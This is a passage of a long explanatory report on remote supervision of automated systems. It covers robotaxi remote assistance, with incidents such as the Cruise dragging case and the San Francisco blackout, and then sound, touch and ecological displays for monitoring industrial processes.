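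Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, gave one of the fullest descriptions of remote assistance in its letter to Markey. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, explains that a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even if it could safely continue without help. The request goes to an available assistant with the right training, who may have to check whether anyone is in the car or suggest a way around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while it waits for the answer, and it usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant then waits for a request from another car.

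The software can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, a car holds back from a suggested path because its sensors have detected a cyclist about to enter it.

Besides giving advice, Tesla's assistants can drive a car at up to 2 mph, or up to 10 mph if its software grants them direct access. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but McNamara writes that nobody has used it outside training.

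| Company | What assistants may do | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, drive at low speed | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
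| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 4.4 feet at 10 mph but less than a foot at 2 mph, so Tesla's speed limits reduce the risk. Nobody has established how much delay is safe when remote assistants only give advice. An extra tenth of a second matters little to an assistant who needs several seconds to study the picture, though Markey's office objects to the longer delay when Waymo's assistants work from abroad.

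Bad advice is a more serious problem. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but the NTSB found that a Waymo had passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But when it has requested help because it can't interpret the scene, it has much less information to check the answer against.

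About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars operate, and leaves collisions and contact with the police to a more experienced team in the United States. Markey's office asked whether the assistant in the school bus case lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Either could explain the mistake, but an assistant in Arizona could also have made it by not looking carefully.

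### What a driver would notice

Waymo's assistants do not watch a car between requests, so they have little chance of noticing a hazard that the software has missed or misjudged. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected standing water, slowed and carried on. The flood swept it into a creek, as CarPro (2026) recounts from Reuters and regulatory filings. A driver in the car would have kept the water in view and had a strong reason to stop, because their own safety was at risk.

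Even after a request, an assistant may lack signals that a driver would get without trying:

- A driver feels a bump through the seat and the steering wheel. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but they still have to work out from the pictures what the car hit.
- A driver can smell smoke or vomit, while an assistant may have to rely on a passenger to report it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a rider who realised she had stepped in dog mess and pressed the call button to tell Waymo. The company sent the car to its depot after her trip.
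- A firefighter can shout at a driver to move. With a robotaxi, the firefighter may have to phone the company, and officials told federal regulators that reaching a person at Waymo took up to three minutes, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which relays a Wired report.
- A driver can hear a passenger's breathing change or see them slump in the mirror. Waymo's staff can look through cameras inside the car and talk to the rider, but Motional's assistants get no pictures or sound from the cabin at all.

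Sensors and a phone call can sometimes make up for this. In December 2025 a woman in San Francisco went into labour on her way to hospital in a Waymo and gave birth in the back seat. The car detected "unusual activity", and an assistant called to check on her and then contacted 911.

### Riders who would not wake up

In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles during a six-minute trip home. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. He woke nearly an hour after the trip had ended, as firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

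Emergency crews in Austin call such riders "sleepers". The city recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, the Los Angeles Times reports. About 3% of such calls end with the passenger going to hospital. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 incidents in 2025, but San Francisco would not release its own figures, and the companies do not publish any.

A taxi driver can shout at a sleeping passenger or shake them by the shoulder. Shaking also helps the driver judge whether the passenger is ill, because someone who mumbles and pushes the hand away is probably not having a heart attack. A remote assistant has only the car's speakers and cabin camera. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack and send a crew who might be needed elsewhere.

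Calling 911 is still right when nobody can see whether the passenger is breathing. Someone whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes, so in a real emergency the firefighters would have reached Kasendar far too late. A sensor that detected breathing could let assistants call sooner for the few passengers in danger and less often for the rest. Robotaxi companies already pay gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open, and they could also pay them to knock on the window when a passenger is clearly breathing.

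The companies had early warning of the problem. When Waymo and its rival Cruise were still running trials in San Francisco, city officials told the state regulator that Cruise staff had called 911 three times in a couple of months for riders who turned out to be asleep, according to Digital Trends. Kasendar said the response made him more likely to ride with Waymo.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

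On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), and the robotaxi hit her too. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it. She survived. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the robotaxi's collision with her for a side impact.

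Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had responded. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm, and that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

According to investigation findings quoted in The Autopian, the car's sensors briefly detected the pedestrian's legs while she was under it, but the software did not classify or track them. One remote assistant described seeing her flung onto the hood and added, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car was already pulling over.

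The audio link had therefore carried an informal signal to someone who could have understood it. But Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the assistants saw that evening. They may have known almost immediately that the car had dragged her, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out on its own early the next morning.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, later that day, the employees who had to explain the accident to regulators learned about the dragging while watching the video with the officials. Some of their colleagues already knew but had not told them.

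Better communication would have helped with the regulators, but probably not with the dragging. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in about five seconds. In that time, an assistant would have had to see the pictures, realise that someone was under the car and send a command to stop. The car started to pull over without waiting for an assistant to do this. A driver who felt the bumps could have braked at once, although the driver of the Nissan had the same signals and drove away.

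Waymo also designed its cars to pull over after a collision, with or without confirmation from an assistant. This makes sense on a busy road, where a stationary car could cause a second crash, but it is dangerous if the software doesn't detect a person under the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. According to Luu's condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, the department alleged that Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved again after the first impact. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

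### When many cars need help at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each assistant (Waymo, 2026). Each request goes to whichever assistant is free, so no assistant watches 43 cars. Waymo would not tell Markey what ratio it aims for. It recalled nearly 3,800 robotaxis after the San Antonio flood, so its fleet has probably grown since February.

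Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Then 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, or 1,400 in ten minutes. If each of the 3,000 cars sent one request an hour, spread evenly, the assistants would receive only about 50 a minute. But if all 3,000 cars sent a request at the same moment, more than half would still be waiting after ten minutes, and the last would wait over 21 minutes. Answering them all within a minute would take 1,500 assistants.

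The 30 seconds is only an assumption, and Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests without an answer. The limit could be lower than 140 a minute, because assistants can take only the types of request they have trained for. Whatever the limit, this staffing works only if cars need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests caused a backlog. Cars waiting for replies then added to the congestion.

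More than 1,500 of the cars became inoperable on the streets, according to Local News Matters. Most got moving again, but people had to move more than 60 out of the way. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called that line 31 times, an official told KTVU. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the state regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

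Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. With a larger fleet and a larger power cut, they left cars standing in the road.

A human driver who reached one of these junctions would also have seen unlit shops and street lamps and realised that the whole area had lost power, so another dark signal would hardly have needed explaining. The cars sent separate requests about separate junctions, and an assistant handling them one at a time could easily have missed the pattern too. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This supplies the missing context during power cuts, but an earthquake or a mass evacuation could produce different questions in equally large numbers.

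Staff in one room might discover a citywide problem by overhearing colleagues deal with the same question, but Waymo's assistants work at four sites in two countries. Other companies have designed their rooms mainly to prevent distraction. Aurora limits irrelevant conversation, and May Mobility uses noise-dampening materials. Those are sensible measures for people studying a picture, but if a room is too quiet, staff can't overhear each other as the London Underground staff usefully did.

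Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case. Someone needs a view of the whole fleet and the authority to withdraw cars before the queue grows. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed cars to park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer robotaxis available or bring in more staff.

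Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed (Fortune, 2025). That seems largely right. Software sent the confirmation requests, but setting the rule for when to send them is part of managing a fleet.

### The safety figures and what they leave out

Waymo's main answer to its critics is its crash record. McNamara writes that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, the company had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. He also argues that the car handles urgent hazards without waiting for a remote assistant's reply, because requests for assistance are not meant to prevent imminent collisions.

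The figures come from Waymo, but the company publishes data behind them, and a difference this large would be hard to explain by chance. If they are roughly right, serious crashes are no more common with robotaxis than with human drivers, even though robotaxis lack a driver's sense of smell and touch. Human drivers have these informal signals, but they also get tired, drunk and distracted.

Crash rates do not count incidents such as an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car, a fire crew waking a passenger or a dispatcher on hold. They also do not show how often assistants prevented or caused mistakes. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, said the power cut showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Waymo's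 crash figures do not contradict her view.

The companies have much of the data needed to measure how well assistants understand a scene. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, and trains them with recordings of real events. May Mobility records its assistants' screens. An experimenter could replay the same events with and without sound, or with different delays, and count the assistants' mistakes. Comparing assistants with drivers who had been in the car would show more about the loss of touch and smell, but it would require recordings of those drivers during the same events. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against the industry's best practice and found that it complied. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't measure how often assistants misread a picture.

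### Rules for remote assistance

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Senator Edward J. Markey asked the agency to investigate the industry's use of assistants, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also announced a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and delay, and require companies to report more (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting requirement could be the most valuable part, because the lack of figures makes it hard to judge whether the other limits are set correctly. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the companies about cars that had driven through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances, and urged them to find solutions.

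States have gone further. Zoox told Markey that it trains its assistants to meet a California requirement. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas decided in 2026 to require licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis there blocked first responders. Such a plan could specify how quickly a company must answer a firefighter's call when hundreds of its cars have stopped. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants every company to use the same procedure for immobilising a car, opening its doors and reaching an assistant, because his crews have no time to look up which model they are dealing with.

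Britain and Germany have written the remote role into national law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators, who are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require a human "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre, and must contact the passengers immediately if it stops because it can't continue safely. Under a duty like that, every stranded passenger would get a call if the operator had enough supervisors to make hundreds of calls at once.

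## Monitoring a process by sound and touch

Robotaxi assistants and most other remote supervisors rely mainly on sight, so they can easily miss a change on a screen they aren't looking at. Someone looking elsewhere can still hear a sound or feel a vibration, as Jim Patterson could hear the paper machine when he was tired on night shifts. A remote supervisor may not be able to hear the machine, but a designer can give it an artificial sound or turn its readings into vibrations.

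### The ARKola bottling plant

Gaver, Smith and O'Shea (1991), in *Effective sounds in complex systems*, tried artificial sounds in ARKola, a simulated soft drink factory. Two people in separate rooms ran the bottling line together, with and without the machine sounds. The sounds depended on the machines' speed and on what had gone wrong. The researchers designed them as a set, so that people could hear the whole line as well as its parts.

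They used auditory icons, which are everyday sounds that stand for events in a computer. Gaver explained in *Auditory Icons* (1989) that someone who hears a car usually notices that something large is speeding towards them, not its pitch or loudness. Frogmore's paper-makers listened in the same way when they heard wet pulp in the vacuum boxes. Gaver therefore varied the apparent size, material and force of the sound's source. *Informative Sound Assists Timing in a Simple Visual Decision-Making Task* contrasts auditory icons with earcons, which are abstract tones whose meaning depends on musical properties such as rhythm and pitch.

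Gaver had already built a version of the Macintosh file manager that worked this way. When the user selected a text file, it sounded like wood, and an application sounded like metal. Larger files made lower sounds. Copying a file sounded like water filling a container, with the pitch rising as the copy progressed. Users had to look at the screen to check the progress bar, but they could hear the water while doing something else. A bottling line could use the same method. The capping machine might clank once for each bottle, with the clanks speeding up as the machine did, and a crash of glass might mean that bottles were falling off the belt.

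Gaver and colleagues observed that sound gave the pairs useful information about processes and problems. It also helped them move between working separately and working together, because they could refer to things they both heard. Gaver's companion paper, *Sound Support for Collaboration* (1991), explains why this is difficult with a screen alone. Partners who divide the work each want to control their own view, but to solve a problem together they need to see the same thing. With sound, each can look at a different part of the factory while both hear all of it. If one partner hears glass breaking in the other's half, they can discuss it without first describing what is on their screens.

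In Kenan and colleagues' study, the separated robot operators used many more words to confirm things. They might have needed less of that talk if both had been able to hear the two robots.

Gaver and colleagues said their observations "suggest" benefits. They had also designed the sounds they were judging, so ARKola is better evidence of how people use such sounds than of how many more faults the sounds help them catch.

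Sounds like these can also hide a fault. If a machine's sound stops when the machine does, the only warning is a gap in the noise, which is easy to miss while other machines are running. A dramatic sound can draw attention away from a costlier fault. Breaking glass, for example, could send both partners to deal with a few lost bottles while a tank ran dry unnoticed. A designer could give a stopped machine its own sound and set the loudness of each fault by its cost, but would have to know the likely faults in advance.

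### Turning a reading into sound

Auditory icons are one kind of sonification, the use of non-speech sound to convey data. A familiar example of sonification is the hospital pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The monitor beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch of the beep drops as saturation falls. An anaesthetist can therefore follow heart rate and oxygen level while looking at the patient.

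The designer first chooses which readings people should hear. Oxygen saturation suits sound because it can fall quickly while the anaesthetist is busy with something else. A reading that staff need once a day, or to two decimal places, is better shown on a screen.

The designer then matches the reading to a property of the sound. The oximeter uses tempo for heart rate and pitch for saturation. Loudness would be less reliable, because it also depends on the volume setting and the listener's distance. The designer must also decide which direction means "more". A lower note for less oxygen seems natural, but many readings have no obvious direction. *Mappings and Metaphors in Auditory Displays* gives the example of voltage, where a higher value could either add harmonics to a tone or remove them. To find out which choices worked best, the study measured how well people ran a simulated crystal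 factory by ear. The participants sat in a sound-attenuated room, which is much quieter than most places where people would use such a display.

The designer then sets the scale. Suppose the beep is at 880 hertz when saturation is 100% and drops by one semitone, the distance between neighbouring piano keys, for each percentage point. At a saturation of *s*%, the frequency is 880 × 2^((*s* − 100)/12) hertz, which gives 740 hertz at 97% and 494 hertz at 90%. Each point sounds like an equal step because people hear pitch differences as frequency ratios. If the beep dropped by a fixed 40 hertz per point instead, the step from 91% to 90% would sound about 70% larger than the step from 100% to 99%. A designer might want that, since low readings are more dangerous, but should choose it deliberately.

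Finally, the sound has to be easy to ignore until something changes, and then hard to ignore. While saturation is steady, the beeps stay at the same pitch and people can stop attending to them. If saturation falls from 98% to 91%, an alarm set at 90% does not sound, but on the semitone scale the beep drops seven steps. That is the size of the leap between the two "twinkles" in the nursery rhyme, so a listener could hardly miss it if it happened within a minute.

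The tone conveys changes better than values. *Combining visualization and sonification techniques for monitoring and analyzing business process execution*, Hildebrandt's doctoral thesis, cites people's ability to detect slight deviations in rhythm and pitch as a reason to monitor by ear. But very few people can name a note heard by itself, so an anaesthetist who arrives halfway through an operation needs to look at the number. A slow decline is also hard to hear. If the saturation fell by one point every ten minutes, each beep would sound like the one before it. An alarm at a fixed limit would eventually catch the decline, so there is good reason to have both the tone and an alarm.

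### Listening while doing other work

Many people who monitor a process also have another job to do. In *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring*, Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma (2016) tested whether continuous sound would help them. Eighteen people solved arithmetic problems while supplying, emptying and maintaining a simulated production line. Each person worked with a screen alone, with a screen and sound alerts, and with a screen and continuous forest sounds.

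*Supplementary Material for "A Sonification System for Process Monitoring as Secondary Task"* (Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma, 2014) describes a system designed to produce a soundscape that users can easily tune out in favour of their main task. A sound can grow louder as a problem approaches, so that someone can load more material before the line stops.

People monitored the line significantly better with the forest than in either of the other conditions. The comparison with alerts matters most, because many control rooms already have those. The arithmetic did not suffer significantly. The study's *Supplementary Material Part A* (2016) gives some of the figures:

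| | Screen only | Screen and alerts | Screen and forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems solved, average | 131 | 127 | 125 |
| Supplies left when participants restocked a machine | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| Times they maintained machine C only after it had stopped | 4 of 65 | 3 of 61 | 1 of 56 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. People solved about 5% fewer problems with the forest than with the screen alone. This may be chance, but 18 people could also be too few to detect a real drop of that size. There were too few late repairs to conclude much from them.

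The restocking figures go against the idea that continuous sound makes people act earlier. If the difference is real, participants may have used the sound to time their work more closely. That would be efficient while the sound was accurate, but would leave less time to recover if a sensor failed.

### Feeling a vehicle from a distance

Supervisors can also get information through touch. With force feedback, a motor in the joystick might push back as a drone approaches a wall, so the operator feels resistance before the drone hits it. A similar force can warn a pilot that an aircraft is nearing its safe flying limits. Vibration usually comes through a seat, a vest or gloves, and where the person feels it can indicate a direction.

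*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviews several uses of touch. Vibrating seats have helped drivers take over from an automated car sooner, though with a trade-off between reaction time and steady steering. Vests have conveyed the position of obstacles on the road. But researchers had nearly always tested touch together with pictures or sound, so it was unclear how much touch could do alone.

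Wang and colleagues tested this with 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University. Participants monitored a simulated self-driving car with eight vehicles around it, and a simulated drone with 14 other drones around it at three heights. In each trial, up to three of the surrounding vehicles or drones suddenly converged on the one being monitored. Participants had pictures from four cameras, a vest with 40 small vibrating motors, or both. A one-second buzz on the back indicated the horizontal direction of each hazard. For the drone, an additional buzz on the chest meant the hazard was above, and one on the abdomen meant it was below.

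After each trial, participants described the hazards and then rated their own awareness and workload. They rated awareness with a version of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique that had possible scores from −23 to 67.

| Average self-rating | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
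| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

(In the text of the paper, the car's awareness score with both is 23.7, but the component scores add up to about 25.4, close to the figure in the paper's own table.)

Across the two vehicles, awareness was significantly higher with the vest alone than with the cameras alone (effect size 0.77). With both, the effect size was 0.80. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. Workload did not differ significantly, but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a small increase.

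The result for the vest alone is less impressive than it looks, because the awareness score subtracts demand and so rises if a situation merely seems simpler. More than half of the vest's advantage over the cameras came from lower ratings for demand. Participants wearing only the vest had blank screens and felt at most a few buzzes, so they may have found the situation less complex because they knew less about it. The vest alone did not significantly improve ratings for understanding, but the vest and cameras together did, with an effect size of 0.86. These results better support adding touch to a screen than replacing the screen.

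Participants also had to report how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order. The paper does not give scores for these answers, although the scores would show whether people knew more or only felt that they did.

The conditions were also easier than in most remote work. A sound alerted participants when the hazards began, so they did not have to stay vigilant through an uneventful hour. The simulation triggered the vest's vibrations, whereas a real operator's vest would depend on sensors and detection software that could miss a drone or mistake a bird for one.

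### Annoyance, masking and learning

A sound that works in an experiment may be unbearable in a control room. Gaver warned that people would stop using auditory icons if they found them annoying or distracting. Hermann, Hildebrandt and colleagues report in *Optimizing Aesthetics and Precision in Sonification for Peripheral Process-Monitoring* that users of an early design found the sounds effective but did not rate them highly for beauty. The team then gave up some function to make the sounds easier to live with. Brewster found no increase in annoyance when he tested interface sounds for his doctoral thesis, but a short test cannot show how people will feel after months of shifts.

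Other designers have borrowed sounds that people already like. Vickers, in *Sonification for Process Monitoring*, describes Peep, which plays recorded natural sounds according to activity on a computer network, and WebMelody, which mixes information about a web server's workload into music the user chooses. Such sounds may be more pleasant, but they can make a change harder to recognise. A listener who doesn't know the song well could mistake a warning for part of the arrangement.

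Sounds can also mask each other, especially when they are similar in pitch. More than 60 auditory warnings sounded during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, although people can normally respond to only one or two at a time. Continuous sounds would add to the noise in a room that already has alarms, and could drown out colleagues. If artificial birdsong had played around the London Underground's controllers, the assistant might have missed the muttered numbers. Headphones would keep the birdsong from everyone else but make it even harder for the wearer to overhear a colleague.

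Designed signals can be quick to learn. Wang and colleagues' participants needed only 8 to 10 minutes to learn the vest's patterns, though they decided for themselves when they were ready. Paper-makers took years to train their senses, but they could eventually interpret noises nobody had explained, while the vest's wearer knows only the meanings the designer assigned.

Designed sound can convey only what the sensors measure, which is the main limit on its ability to replace informal signals. If a designer turns a pump's flow and pressure into sound, the pump will sound healthy while its seal burns, as long as both readings stay normal. A false reading will also produce a false sound. At Taum Sauk, the water level readings were wrong, so even a perfectly designed tone based on them could have sounded normal to the operators as the reservoir overflowed.

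### Microphones or designed sound

A microphone beside the pump could pick up a squeal from the seal even if nobody had thought to listen for one. It would also pick up brief knocks that a tone based on one-minute averages would hide. Both sounds are real informal signals, but the supervisor still can't smell the pump, and loses some detail if the equipment compresses the sound or filters out "noise".

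Raw sound is much less useful for monitoring anything that happens silently. An anaesthetist cannot hear the oxygen in a patient's blood, so the oximeter's tone adds to what their own senses provide. Designed sound can also be far more comfortable than raw sound. *A Perceptual Study of Sound Ecology in Peripheral Sonification* concerns a form of 3D printing that melts metal wire with high-voltage current. The process is noisy, full of flashes and unpleasant to be near, so the researchers are developing a background soundscape that would let operators monitor it from further away. A live microphone would expose operators to much of the same noise.

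The choice between live and designed sound also depends on how many machines one person supervises. Live sound from six ships' engine rooms, for example, would blur together. A designer could give each machine a distinct sound and keep most of them quiet, which would be easier to follow because it leaves out much of what live sound carries.

Engineers can also play the signal from a vibration sensor directly through a loudspeaker. They still have to choose where to put the sensor, but they don't have to decide beforehand which patterns matter. A remote supervisor who already knew how a healthy bearing sounded could have used this to detect something like the failing bearing at Frogmore.

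A site could combine these methods by using designed sound to monitor all its machines and letting the supervisor open a microphone at any of them. NASA's controllers did something similar when they heard about a problem on the Flight Director loop and turned to a Front-to-Back loop for the details. But a supervisor who opened a microphone only after a reading changed would still miss the burning seal. Listening to each machine for a minute every few hours, like an engineer making rounds, would give the supervisor some chance of hearing it and help them learn how the machines normally sound.

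## Ecological interface design: displays that show how a plant's parts depend on each other

Designers choose most of the pictures and sounds in a control room, but operators also make signals for themselves. Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear power plants for the field studies in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (2000). The instruments in one control room were almost all analog and hard-wired, while the other room was newer and slightly more computerized. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, a talk about the research, Roth described watching a plant run normally as closer to problem-solving than to a vigilance task. People commonly assume it is a vigilance task, like the ones in the experiments that Bainbridge cited.

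The operators at both plants had found ways to suppress meaningless changes on the panels and to make important readings stand out. They also created information that the designers had not provided, for example by changing alarm limits or writing themselves reminders. Roth called this "finishing the design".

Suppose a tank takes three hours to fill. An operator could use its high-level alarm as a timer by lowering its threshold so that it sounds shortly before the valve needs to be closed. Colleagues who know about the change will understand the alarm, but someone who comes on shift later may take it for a fault.

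If a company moves this operator's job to a remote centre and copies every instrument on the panel as designed, it will leave out the lowered alarm and the handwritten reminder, which are not on any drawing. A dashboard that operators can't alter also prevents them from making new cues. A remote centre could let them set temporary alarms and attach notes to readings, as long as everyone can see who made each change and the next shift has to renew or remove it.

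### Faults as broken relationships

Vicente had earlier worked with the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen on displays for unforeseen faults. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) traces the idea to research that began in the 1960s at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Researchers there first studied equipment reliability, but they came to think that the operator mattered just as much. They reviewed 29 serious cases at nuclear plants and 100 air accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated. Under normal conditions, an experienced operator could often make up for a poor display.

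After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, designers commonly chose a set of possible events and worked out what an operator would need to know to diagnose each one. That method can't help with an event outside the set. Vicente and Rasmussen started instead from how a plant normally runs. A working plant obeys certain relationships, which they called constraints, some because of physics and some because of how its builders connected it. A fault breaks at least one constraint. If a display shows whether the constraints hold, an operator can notice a fault that no one predicted.

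This gives a remote supervisor a little of the ability that someone walking the plant has to notice that something is wrong before knowing what it is. But the designer has to identify the constraints first.

To do this, the designer describes the whole plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen call this description an abstraction hierarchy. They found five levels useful for process plants, although the number varies with the type of work.

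| Level | What it describes | For an invented water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Supplying a customer with 8 litres a minute |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy or information | Water in, minus water out, equals the change in the water stored |
| Generalized function | The basic jobs the plant does | Pumping, storing and releasing water |
| Physical function | The components and their connections | A pump, two valves, a tank and the pipes between them |
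| Physical form | What the parts look like and where they are | The pump stands against the north wall, behind the tank |

A reader can move down the table to see how the plant achieves its purpose, or up to see why a part matters. Moving between levels also narrows the search for a fault. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example, a television repairer first works out that the power supply has failed, then looks only at the components connected to it. They cite studies of chess players, programmers and nuclear operators whose reasoning fitted these levels and usually began with the broad ones. This is only modest support, because a researcher who already has the levels in mind can fit many kinds of reasoning to them.

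### A worked example

Suppose the tank in the table contains 500 litres. Water enters at 10 litres a minute and leaves at 8, so the tank must gain 2 litres a minute and hold 520 after ten minutes. If the level gauge still shows 500, the readings break this constraint, and either 20 litres have leaked out or an instrument is wrong. An alarm might not sound, because each reading may be normal on its own.

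A second relationship can help show which it is. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram, so if the tank stands on a scale, the weight of the water in kilograms should match the gauge reading in litres.

| After ten minutes | Contents expected from the flows | Level gauge | Weight of the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 520 litres | 520 litres | 520 kg |
| Level gauge stuck | 520 litres | 500 litres | 520 kg |
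| Leak of 2 litres a minute | 520 litres | 500 litres | 500 kg |

If the scale shows 520 kilograms, the water is in the tank and the gauge is wrong. If it shows 500, the gauge is right and the missing water isn't in the tank. The tank may be leaking, or the inflow meter may be reading 10 litres a minute when only 8 are arriving. To tell which, the operator needs another relationship, such as the one between the pump's speed and the flow it should produce. Each added relationship rules out some explanations, but most require another sensor.

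Neither the operators at Taum Sauk nor the staff in Edmonton had a display that made this kind of mismatch hard to miss.

Instruments are never exact, so the two sides of a relationship will always differ a little. If each flow meter in the example could be wrong by 1%, the contents should rise by between 1.8 and 2.2 litres a minute, and a leak of 2 litres a minute would be obvious. But if the same tank took in 1,000 litres a minute and released 998, a 1% error in each meter would allow anything from a fall of 18 litres a minute to a rise of 22, which would hide the leak. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged this problem and called for experiments on how well operators cope with it.

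### Making the relationship visible

An operator could do the arithmetic above with three ordinary dials. In a companion paper, Vicente and Rasmussen criticised the standard practice of giving each sensor its own indicator, because the operator then has to combine the readings mentally. Here, that means subtracting 8 from 10, remembering the level from ten minutes earlier and noticing that it should have changed, which a busy operator may never think to do.

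An ecological display shows graphically how related measurements compare. For example, it could show a tank's inflow as a bar above the tank and its outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical. If more water is entering than leaving, the line leans, which means the level should be rising. If the level isn't moving, an operator can see the mismatch at a glance.

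Ecological interfaces use pictures because people perceive quickly and with little effort, while step-by-step reasoning is slow and occasionally goes badly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers were more than ten times as spread out as the judgements by eye, which were rarely exact but nearly always close. A supervisor who has to notice that something is wrong usually needs a close answer more than an exact one.

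Perception can also mislead if the display shows the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island, the operators judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling system from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This normally worked, but the level became misleading when the cooling water began to boil and steam pockets formed, and the operators kept trusting it. Vicente and Rasmussen argued that the display should have shown directly that the water had reached its boiling point at that pressure, which would have given the operators a cue that stayed valid in an unfamiliar situation.

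They also wanted operators to act on the display itself, with a mouse or trackball instead of typed commands, and to see every level of the hierarchy on it. The screen would then show the network of causes and effects that operators otherwise have to keep in their heads.

### Tests in the laboratory and in a nuclear simulator

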